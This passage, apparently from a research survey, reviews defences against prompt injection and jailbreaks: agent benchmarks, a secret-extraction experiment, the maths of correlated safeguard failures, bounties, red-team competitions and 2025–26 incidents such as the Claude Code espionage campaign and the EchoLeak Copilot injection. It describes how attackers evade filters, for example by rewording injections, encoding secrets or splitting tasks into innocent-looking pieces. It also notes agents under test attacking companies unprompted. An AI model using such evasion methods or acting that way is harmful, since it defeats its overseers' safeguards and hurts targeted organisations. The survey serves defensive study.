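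*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a smaller drop in usefulness with another permission system. With simulated approvals, Claude Sonnet 4.6's usefulness on AgentDojo fell by 8.6 percentage points. The paper's security test also excludes the model's own resistance to attacks. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserts the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had been completely fooled. This is a good way to test containment, because a low attack success rate can't be due to the model ignoring the injection.

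### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Designs that fix the plan at the start have an advantage on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. They wrote 60 harder tasks involving shopping, software projects and everyday errands. These tasks take about seven steps on average, compared with three and a half in AgentDojo. Each one includes a genuine instruction from a third party that the agent has to follow, such as a shop's request to log in before paying.

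CaMeL completed far fewer tasks because it couldn't add steps that became necessary after a task had begun. Progent, which controls which tools an agent may use, also became much less useful, because accurate rules are harder to write for a larger set of tools. Li and colleagues conclude that almost all of the ten defences they tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

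*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, using a language model to rewrite injections according to how well earlier versions had worked. On GPT-4o mini, five defences stopped almost all of the fixed attacks, but the rewritten attacks got past all of those except Progent. One detector that had blocked every fixed attack let through 28 per cent of the rewritten ones. Rewording an injection may fool the model into requesting a forbidden tool, but it doesn't change Progent's rule against using that tool.

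Attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the model to follow instructions in a text, as in "do what this email says", than when the user named the action. CaMeL can't plan safely for a request to follow an email's instructions, because the plan is in the email. Ma and colleagues note that people often give agents loosely specified tasks, since the point of an agent is to delegate the details. A firm that wants an agent to run its whole inbox has to let it act on strangers' messages and give it access to most of the firm's business. Permissions can still cap the harm such an agent does, but the cap may be very high.

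### A filter for exact strings

Containment can also be a simple check on what leaves the system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested one such check. The researchers are from the University of Michigan and Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. They put three secrets, such as a database access code, into the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and switched off its built-in safety filters. An automated attacker running on the same model then tried to extract the secrets, sending ten messages per round and using the replies to improve the next ten.

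A reply scored 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the chatbot's hidden name and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the system prompt. The team made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations:

- one with no defence;
- five with a single defence that either screened the user's messages or added security instructions, markers or priorities to the prompt;
- one with only an output filter, which is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt;
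- one with all the defences together;
- one with all of them except the output filter.

After 25 rounds, all five defences had leaked when used alone, but none had failed completely. In longer tests, each reached a score of at least 0.9 within 300 rounds. Message screening failed first, at round 39, and security instructions at both ends of the prompt lasted the longest, to round 277. Scores usually stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round, so a short test would have missed the failure. Three commercial models with their normal safety settings and no added defence also revealed all three secrets. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 reached their highest scores within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds.

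The two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000.) This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter and the scoring both checked for exact strings, so the filter blocked almost everything the scoring could have counted as a leak. If the model had encoded a secret, the reply would have passed the filter and scored zero. Because the attacker built on its highest-scoring attacks, it was also unlikely to develop ways to extract encoded secrets.

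Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoded or paraphrased secrets could escape both checks. They suggest adding a filter that judges meaning, but the theorem by Glukhov and colleagues implies that no useful filter can recognise every code from the reply alone.

The paper's claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke is also too broad. Each did when used alone, but when the team combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something and none scored above 0.10. A single secret would have scored 0.30, so no attack extracted one in a form the scoring could recognise. These results also contradict the paper's claim of "complete disclosure across all nine configurations". The paper advises companies to restrict sensitive systems to trusted staff until tools like Swept AI's have verified their defences, and Swept AI would profit from that advice.

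Its advice to keep secrets out of prompts is sound and doesn't depend on the experiment. If a chatbot needs information from a database, a separate program can hold the password and run the query. An attacker may still get the chatbot to request the wrong records but can't extract a password the model never received.

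## Experiments on stacking several defences

Every defence described so far misses some attacks, so companies usually combine several. If two defences each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. A third such defence would leave one attack in 1,000. This is the usual case for a layered defence in which any one layer can block a request. (Anthropic's two-stage classifiers serve a different purpose, since the second stage can clear a request that the first one flagged.)

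But misses are rarely independent. As Alotaibi and Ahmed explain in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the share of attacks that both defences miss is exactly

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both defences always miss the same attacks. If both miss rates are 10 per cent, the square root is 0.09. At ρ = 0.5 the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 per cent. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first defence misses 100. The second stops 45 of these, but would stop 90 if the misses were independent.

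### Shared failures in reliability engineering

Long before language models existed, some engineers tried to make safety-critical software more reliable by having separate teams write different versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would contain different mistakes. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the research in *Modelling software design diversity* and concluded that the failures could not be assumed to be independent. Using several versions did improve reliability, but it was hard to establish by how much.

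Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the same mathematics to intrusion detectors, which are programs that look for attacks on a computer network. Let θ₁(*x*) and θ₂(*x*) be the probabilities that two detectors miss a particular attack *x*. Even if the detectors fail independently on each particular attack, the probability that both miss the next, unknown attack is

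*Q*₁*Q*₂ + cov(θ₁, θ₂).

*Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the average miss rates. The covariance, cov, is positive if attacks that are hard for one detector also tend to be hard for the other. Suppose one attack in ten is hard, and each detector misses 73 per cent of the hard attacks and 3 per cent of the rest. Each detector then misses 10 per cent of all attacks, and 5.4 per cent get past both. This can happen even if the detectors share no code or training data. In some experiments on software, the covariance was far larger than the product of the failure rates.

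The covariance can also be negative, which is better than independence. Suppose half of all attacks are jailbreaks and half are prompt injections. One detector misses 2 per cent of the jailbreaks and 18 per cent of the injections, and the other does the reverse. Each misses 10 per cent overall, but if their misses are independent within each type of attack, only 0.36 per cent of attacks get past both. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend choosing layers that are strong where the others are weak, even if they don't have the best averages. To do this, a defender needs miss rates for each type of attack, which published tests of intrusion detectors rarely gave. Attackers also control the mix of attacks and can switch to whichever type gets through.

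### Three questions about seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested how far this reasoning applies to language models. They protected two open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, with seven safeguards:

- a filter that blocks text to which the model assigns a very low probability;
- a statistical filter for unusual tokens, which doesn't use a model;
- a guard classifier with 8 billion parameters, which checks both the request and the reply;
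- a linear probe on an early layer of the model;
- a linear probe on a middle layer;
- a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse;
- a voting system, which gives the model four copies of the request with some characters changed, and returns a reply from the majority, whether that is to answer or to refuse.

They set the thresholds of the filters and probes to block about 1 per cent of ordinary instructions. They then tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests from a public benchmark, using two kinds of attack that adapted to each safeguard. In one, a program combined the request with stock sentences and repeatedly improved the most effective combinations. In the other, a language model rewrote the request after reading the target's reply. They ran each attack three times.

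The study distinguishes three questions:

- Can an attacker get the same harmful answers past each defence, using a different prompt for each?
- Do two defences fail on the same prompt?
- How often does an attacker succeed against all the defences together?

Stacked defences can block every prompt in a test and still fail against a new one. Suppose an attacker wants instructions for picking a lock. A fluent story gets past a filter for strange text, but a guard classifier blocks it. A string of strange characters gets past the classifier, but the filter blocks it. The joint miss rate on these two prompts is zero, but the attacker might still find a third prompt that beats both defences. One layer may also change what the next one receives, for instance by altering characters in the request.

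### A guard classifier that failed against another attack

The table gives Vicuna's results for each safeguard used alone. The attack success rates are percentages by goal, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the percentage of 100 harmless requests that the system didn't answer.

| Safeguard | Success of recombined sentences | Success of a rewriting model | Harmless requests refused |
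|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 22 | 8 |
| Low-probability filter | 72 | 24 | 8 |
| Unusual-token filter | 74 | 24 | 8 |
| Early-layer probe | 75 | 21 | 15 |
| Middle-layer probe | 73 | 21 | 26 |
| System prompt | 75 | 7 | 39 |
| Voting | 65 | 19 | 20 |
| Guard classifier | 3 | 19 | 26 |

Against recombined sentences, the guard classifier did nearly all the work. Voting helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. (A rate slightly above 74 doesn't mean that a safeguard helped the attacker, because those attacks started from prompts that had already worked on the unprotected model.)

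The middle-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.93 for distinguishing the benchmark's harmful requests from its harmless ones, and it blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original form. But it blocked none of the 300 prompts made to attack it, and only 30 of 700 prompts made to attack the other safeguards or the unprotected model. The early-layer probe distinguished two collections of harmless text better than it distinguished harmful from harmless requests, so it had largely learned to recognise topics.

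The guard classifier worked against the other attack but barely helped against the rewriting model, which succeeded 19 per cent of the time with the guard and 22 per cent without it. More attempts can't explain the difference, since the rewriting model typically tried 24 prompts per request and the other attack tried 720. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard recognised the other attack's stock sentences as signs of a jailbreak, whereas the rewriting model made the request itself look harmless.

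The system prompt, by contrast, did nothing against recombined sentences but reduced the rewriting model's success from 22 to 7 per cent. A developer who had tried only one of the attacks would have kept one of these safeguards and discarded the other. The two complement each other in the way Littlewood and Strigini recommend, although the system prompt made the model refuse many harmless requests. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked combined these two safeguards.

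How well a safeguard worked also depended on the model. On identical prompts, voting reduced attack success on Vicuna from 76 to 54 per cent, but on Llama 2 the rate was 17 per cent with voting and 15 without. Voting is meant to work because changing a few characters spoils an attack, so the model refuses most of the altered copies. On Llama 2, the changes may sometimes have led the model to answer prompts it would otherwise have refused.

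### Correlations that appear without any safeguard

Alotaibi and Ahmed next compared which of the 100 requests the recombining program had got past each safeguard on Vicuna. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard classifier, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Repeated runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.03, which was well within the measurement error, so the correlations aren't strong evidence that the safeguards have common weaknesses.

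The safeguards' failures were correlated because the model gives some harmful answers readily and others only rarely, whatever safeguard surrounds it. After the team allowed for how easily the unprotected model gave each answer, the average correlation among the 15 pairs of safeguards fell from 0.59 to 0.17. Similarly, both intrusion detectors in the example tended to miss the hard attacks. The experiment provides no evidence that similarities between the safeguards caused them to fail together.

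Correlations are also most informative about safeguards that stop some attacks but still fail fairly often, and we can learn little from them about safeguards that work well. Attacking a model behind a filter that blocks nothing is the same as attacking the unprotected model again, so we should expect a correlation near 0.62. When the team gave all the safeguards the same 800 prompts, the low-probability filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything. Pairs that included the guard classifier had correlations near zero because it let through too few attacks to compare.

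A safeguard that blocks many prompts is not necessarily useful. With Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so the attacker succeeded on almost the same prompts as without it.

### Attacking the whole stack

A developer who has tested each safeguard separately might predict that an attacker can beat the whole stack only on requests where he beat every safeguard individually. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with the results of attacks on the whole stack. The table shows the percentage of requests on which recombined sentences succeeded against Vicuna.

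| Safeguards used together | Predicted success | Actual success | Success against the best one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| All except the guard classifier | 47 | 57 | 65 |
| Both text filters | 65 | 72 | 72 |
| Both probes | 67 | 75 | 73 |
| Middle-layer probe and system prompt | 67 | 76 | 73 |
| Unusual-token filter and voting | 59 | 66 | 65 |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The six safeguards without the guard did better than the strongest of them, but with less than half the expected improvement. They also fell short on Llama 2, where 6 per cent of attacks succeeded instead of the predicted 1 per cent. With all seven safeguards, none of 300 attempted attacks on Llama 2 succeeded.

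Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance may explain much of it, because an attack that fails on a request in one run may succeed in another. Two runs against the unprotected Vicuna, each succeeding on 74 per cent of requests with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67 per cent, by the formula for correlated misses. The developer's method would therefore predict that two safeguards that do nothing reduce attack success by 7 percentage points. The gaps for the four pairs were between 7 and 9 points. Whatever the cause, the prediction is too optimistic, so a developer has to attack the whole stack to learn how strong it is.

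False refusals give better evidence that the safeguards interfere with each other. Of the 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was used alone. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Luck in finding attacks can't explain this, because the harmless requests involved no attack. Both the system prompt and voting change how the model responds, so it may answer a question with either one alone but refuse it with both. The stack also refused 398 of 400 other harmless requests from a test designed to reveal needless refusals.

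Adding the other six safeguards to the guard classifier reduced the success rate of recombined sentences from 3 to 2 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, but increased false refusals from 26 to 83 per cent.

The exact rates are a poor guide to current commercial systems, because Vicuna and Llama 2 are small models from 2023 and a company would not deploy safeguards that refused so many harmless requests. The study also didn't test prompt injection or longer conversations. Other combinations have done better. Deep and colleagues' prompt defences, for example, allowed far less leakage together than any did alone. But McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *STACK* that an attacker can defeat even a more elaborate safeguard pipeline stage by stage.

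### Fixed rules and language-model judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured correlated failures with newer models. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 judged whether an agent should be allowed to carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a database. In 50 of 112 batches, the service used Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 5. Yang compared the models with 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. Of the 1,119 actions in the test, 560 should have been blocked.

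Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1 per cent of the actions would have got past both models, but 5.2 per cent did, a correlation of about 0.43. The rules alone missed 13.4 per cent. Only 1.3 per cent got past both the rules and Opus, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

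*n* = log *P* / log *g*,

where *P* is the joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For Haiku and Opus, *n* is about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of what an independent one would have. When Yang counted requests for human review as misses, pairs of judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers and all four judges about 1.65, while the rules with one judge were worth between 1.9 and 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were worth about 1.3 layers together.

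A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rules' miss rate from 13.4 to 10.0 per cent, but they caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. A judge can also look accurate because it refers difficult cases to a person. GPT-5.5 asked for human review of 47 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4 per cent if those requests counted as catches and 9.8 per cent if they didn't, so the lower figure depends on a person being available to stop the action.

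The near-independence of the rules and the judges is encouraging, but Yang warns against relying on it. The rules missed 53 per cent of the dangerous actions in a collection they hadn't been designed for, which covered cloud services and other infrastructure. In a test with another team's collection of risky commands, every layer missed most cases, and the rules' misses overlapped much more with the judges'. Yang also used a fixed set of actions, whereas an attacker who knew the rules could write a dangerous action that matched none of them and then reword it until the judge accepted it.

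### When another layer is worth its false refusals

Another layer of defence helps only with attacks that get past all the existing ones, and it also refuses some harmless requests that the system would otherwise have answered. Suppose a service receives a million requests, including 100 attacks, and its existing defence misses ten of the attacks. A new layer that also misses 10 per cent of attacks would stop nine of those ten if its misses were independent of the existing defence's, but only four or five if the correlation between them were 0.5. If the new layer refused an extra 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, the service would turn away about 1,000 of them, which is about 110 for each attack stopped if the misses were independent and about 220 if they were correlated. A company might accept either rate to avoid helping someone make a chemical weapon, but might accept neither to stop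 a chatbot from swearing.

To find these numbers, the company has to run the complete system with and without the new layer, on harmless requests and on several kinds of adaptive attack. The layer is more likely to be worth adding if it works differently from the others. For example, the plumbing firm would probably gain more from a rule that its assistant can send invoices only to existing customers than from a second guard classifier. The rule would inconvenience the firm mainly when it billed a new customer.

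## What happens when people try to break protected systems

In most of the experiments so far, the attackers were computer programs or the researchers themselves. Developers and governments also pay outsiders to attack AI systems, which is called red-teaming. In a bug bounty, a company pays anyone who reports a working attack. In a red-team competition, an organiser gives many people the same targets and rewards the most successful. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such competitions are better than fixed tests at showing how a defence will hold up against real attackers.

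The results are harder to apply to other attackers. Nobody knows how the entrants compare with real criminals in skill or money. Organisers rarely ask the same people to attack an unprotected version, so a low success rate could mean a strong defence or weak attackers. Failures also tend to go unrecorded, because someone who gives up after a week has no reason to file a report. Some successes may go unrecorded too, since someone who finds a valuable jailbreak may prefer to keep it secret. Prizes also influence the results. In the human competition that accompanied *The Attacker Moves Second*, the shortest successful prompt for each challenge earned $200, which encouraged people to shorten old attacks as well as look for new ones.

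### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic held its first large bounty on its classifiers in 2024, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none found one. But they were attacking a prototype that refused 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a more usable version for a week. Of 339 participants, four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

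Later bounties paid up to $35,000 for attacks on the four newer versions of the classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues recorded how long the attacks took to develop. Testers found four jailbreaks for the oldest design that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers estimated that these took 27 hours on average. They found one such jailbreak for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none in about 1,736 hours for the newest system, which combines a probe with a classifier. The newest system had one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and got the model to answer six or seven of the questions.

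A bounty can miss jailbreaks that exist. The previous design ran a classifier that needs little compute, followed by one that needs more. No tester in its bounty found a jailbreak that got the system to answer every question in nearly full detail, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic also found that bugs in the software around a classifier can act as jailbreaks, however good the classifier is.

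The counts are Anthropic's own, and language models graded the answers. The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and the non-profit research group FAR.AI tested versions of the system, but their tests were not an independent check of these figures.

### Two competitions against agents

In spring 2025, the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a month-long competition in which entrants attacked models acting as agents in 44 simulated jobs. One agent acted as a medical clerk that could look up 100 patients but was forbidden to tell one patient about another. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller follow-up competition that allowed only prompt injection.

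| | 2025 competition | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models that nobody broke | 0 | 0 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

About 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded in the first competition and 3.2 per cent in the second. The tasks were different, so the similar rates don't mean that agents had made no progress. In the first competition, held in 2025, entrants could also attack an agent by talking to it as its user. In the second, an injection usually counted only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it.

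Some models were much harder to break than others. In the second competition, 0.5 per cent of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini in all of them. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and Dziemian and colleagues think a model's training matters more than its general ability.

For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, rather than levelling off as one would expect if entrants were running out of flaws to exploit. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an entrant could score again by changing a few words of a successful attack. The steady rise therefore does not show that each success exposed a new flaw.

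Entrants could read the conversation before their injection and knew exactly which action to trigger. A stranger attacking a plumbing firm's agent by email knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to attacks that get only one turn. But that bound assumes real attackers are no better than the entrants, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

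The organisers later replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, whereas none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. An attacker who can break the best-defended model can therefore probably break the rest. Opus failed against 2.5 per cent of the replayed attacks, five times its failure rate in the competition, because every replayed attack had already worked on at least one model.

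These results have had more outside scrutiny than most. The UK Institute and its American counterpart coordinated the judging in 2025, and staff from both co-wrote the later study. But the developers helped sponsor both contests, and some of their employees also co-wrote that study. Gray Swan plans to repeat the injection contest every quarter with new scenarios and models.

### Hours and dollars per jailbreak

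The UK Institute's own specialists also attack systems, in partnership with the companies that make them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the Institute says these specialists found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers that were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The effort required varied widely. The Institute's experts tried to get two leading models, released six months apart, to help with biological misuse. They broke through the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known vulnerability. The second took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

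Two unnamed models are too few to establish a trend. Biology is also one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the Institute usually found it much easier to get models to comply with other malicious requests. Basic jailbreaks that anyone can find still worked on some recent systems. Downloadable models were especially weak because users can remove the safeguards. The Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences.

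For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI built a toolkit that recombines known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It then estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for every subject in the test and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost over $14,000.

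This is consistent with the UK Institute's record of breaking every system it tested, because the toolkit only recombined old attacks, while the Institute's experts could invent new ones. FAR.AI also held some attacks back. Its headline prices assume a low-effort attacker, and it found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

### Prompt injection in the system cards

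Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic describes how it tested the model. The card gives an attack success rate of 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent for 15. With 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5 per cent against Muse Spark, the best result for a model not made by Anthropic. According to TechFeed, the test uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, the UK Institute and CAISI after its models had come close to a perfect score on an older test.

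Outsiders helped build the test, but Anthropic published the scores, including those for its competitors' models. The Gray Swan competition gives some independent support, since Claude models also did best there, but it covered older models. All these figures predate GPT-6 Astra.

The available comparison that includes Google's models is an earlier Gray Swan test, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In that test, 100 strong attacks succeeded 63 per cent of the time against Opus 4.5 and up to 92 per cent of the time against other models, which included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Neither set of figures can be compared with Google's own experiments on Gemini 2.5, because those measured how many conversations a single optimised text could hijack.

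How often attacks succeed also depends on the model's task and on whether extra safeguards are running. VentureBeat cites figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. When up to 200 attempts were allowed, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

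Anthropic reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 web browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. It is unclear whether extra safeguards were running. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent faces, this result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2 per cent.

### Why the number of attempts matters

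If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1 per cent success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

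Real attempts are not independent, though. The table compares the published rates for Claude models with those calculated by applying the formula to their single-attempt rates.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
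| Opus 4.6, using a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, newer test | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer test | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The reported rates are all lower than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 2 per cent of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half. The average success rate is 1 per cent, but after 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has succeeded in only 43 per cent of them, rather than the 63 per cent the formula predicts. The formula can also predict too low a rate when the attacker is a person rather than a fixed collection of attacks, because someone who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

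### When failed attempts have consequences

Bounties and competitions let people fail as often as they like, and Anthropic even gave its later testers free access. A customer of an ordinary service might lose his account. Suppose the company notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and closes the account at once. Each attempt then ends in success with probability *p*, in a closed account with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, or in another try. The chance that the attacker succeeds before he loses the account is therefore

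*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

With *p* at 1 per cent, an attacker who can try for ever will eventually succeed. If the company notices one failure in ten, his chance falls to 9 per cent. If it notices half of them, his chance is 2 per cent. In that case, the company could wait for the third failure it notices before acting, to spare customers who trigger a false alarm, and the attacker's chance would still be only about 6 per cent.

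But he can open another account. With a 9 per cent chance of success per account, he would need about 11 on average, and with 50 he would be almost certain to succeed. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to get new accounts and whether the company can tell that they belong to the same person.

Anthropic's figures suggest that persistent attackers would be easy to notice. When Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts, they included only testers who had more than 5 per cent of their queries refused, assuming that the others were using the free access for something else. A tester at that threshold would be refused five times in 100 queries, while an average customer of the newest system would be refused once in 2,000. A chemist would be refused more often than the average customer, so someone should still read the conversations before closing an account. A careful attacker might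 also stay below the threshold.

Closing accounts does much less against prompt injection, because the attacker needn't be a customer of the service he attacks. If one injection in 500 works, a criminal who sends one email to each of 10,000 firms that use the same assistant can expect about 20 successes, and no firm will see more than one failed attempt. He can also practise on his own copy of the assistant and send only what works. When Dziemian and colleagues retried successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The victim would have no chance to notice the practice attempts, though the developer might.

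### Whether a higher cost is enough

FAR.AI measures security by how expensive and difficult an attack is. On this view, a defence needn't stop every attack if most attackers will run out of money or patience, or attract enough attention to be caught. The opposing view is that a determined attacker still gets in. The UK Institute broke every system it tested, and competitors broke every model they were given. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

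Which view is right depends largely on the attacker. At $150 an hour for an expert, the seven-hour jailbreak cost about $1,000, and even $14,000 is very little for a government or a ransomware gang. Either sum could be a serious obstacle for a lone novice, who would also need much longer to find an attack. This matters because novices probably have the most to gain from a model's help with a dangerous task.

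The difficulty of finding a jailbreak protects against novices only while the jailbreak stays secret. The Institute's attack took just 10 minutes because someone else had already found the vulnerability and made it public. Developers therefore also have to block new jailbreaks before they spread, as Peng and colleagues tried to do with their rapidly updated guard. The Institute argues only that safeguards can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and other defenders time to prepare.

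An attacker who wants a model's help can also choose whichever capable model is cheapest to jailbreak. Making Claude ten times harder to jailbreak would do little to stop a criminal who can get the same help from Grok for $24. In a prompt injection attack, however, the victim chooses the model, so a firm that switches to a more resistant one immediately lowers its own risk, even if every other firm keeps a weaker model.

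## What incidents in 2025 and 2026 show

The incidents that companies reported in 2025 and 2026 are most useful for showing which safeguards detected problems and how long they took. The organiser of a competition records every attack, but outside a competition nobody may be watching, and a company can take months to learn what its model has done.

The incidents had different causes. Outsiders misused a model for espionage, and a stranger could hijack an office assistant by sending an email. In 2026, agents under test attacked real companies without being hijacked or asked to. A provider can stop a spy by closing the spy's account, but this doesn't help when an innocent user's assistant is hijacked or when the provider is running the agent itself.

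### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, attributes the activity to a group working for the Chinese state. According to SecureWorld's news report *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and Claude Code carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the intrusion work.

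Claude's training to refuse failed to stop the group, which claimed to be doing defensive security work and split its attacks into tasks that looked innocent one at a time. Glukhov and colleagues had described this weakness in 2023. Anthropic's threat intelligence team uncovered the campaign. Over about ten days, it closed the accounts it identified and warned affected organisations. The group broke into only a small number of its targets. Claude also accidentally hindered the group by sometimes inventing login details or presenting public information as secret. Anthropic afterwards expanded its detection and built better classifiers for this kind of activity.

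The campaign needed a great many requests, so investigators had a pattern to find. Someone who needs only one dangerous answer leaves much less evidence. This was not an isolated case. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 labels for groups or campaigns under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report.

### A poisoned email and Microsoft's Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security research group, found that an outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee and get Copilot to send out company data, without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, but the researchers' email got past it.

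Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months later, so customers had nothing to install. The company said it knew of no customer who had been attacked. The harm was limited because researchers found the flaw before any known criminal did, not because of a safeguard in the product.

The repair blocked one method of attack on Copilot. The underlying model can still treat an email as an instruction, so an injection that uses a different method might work.

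### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

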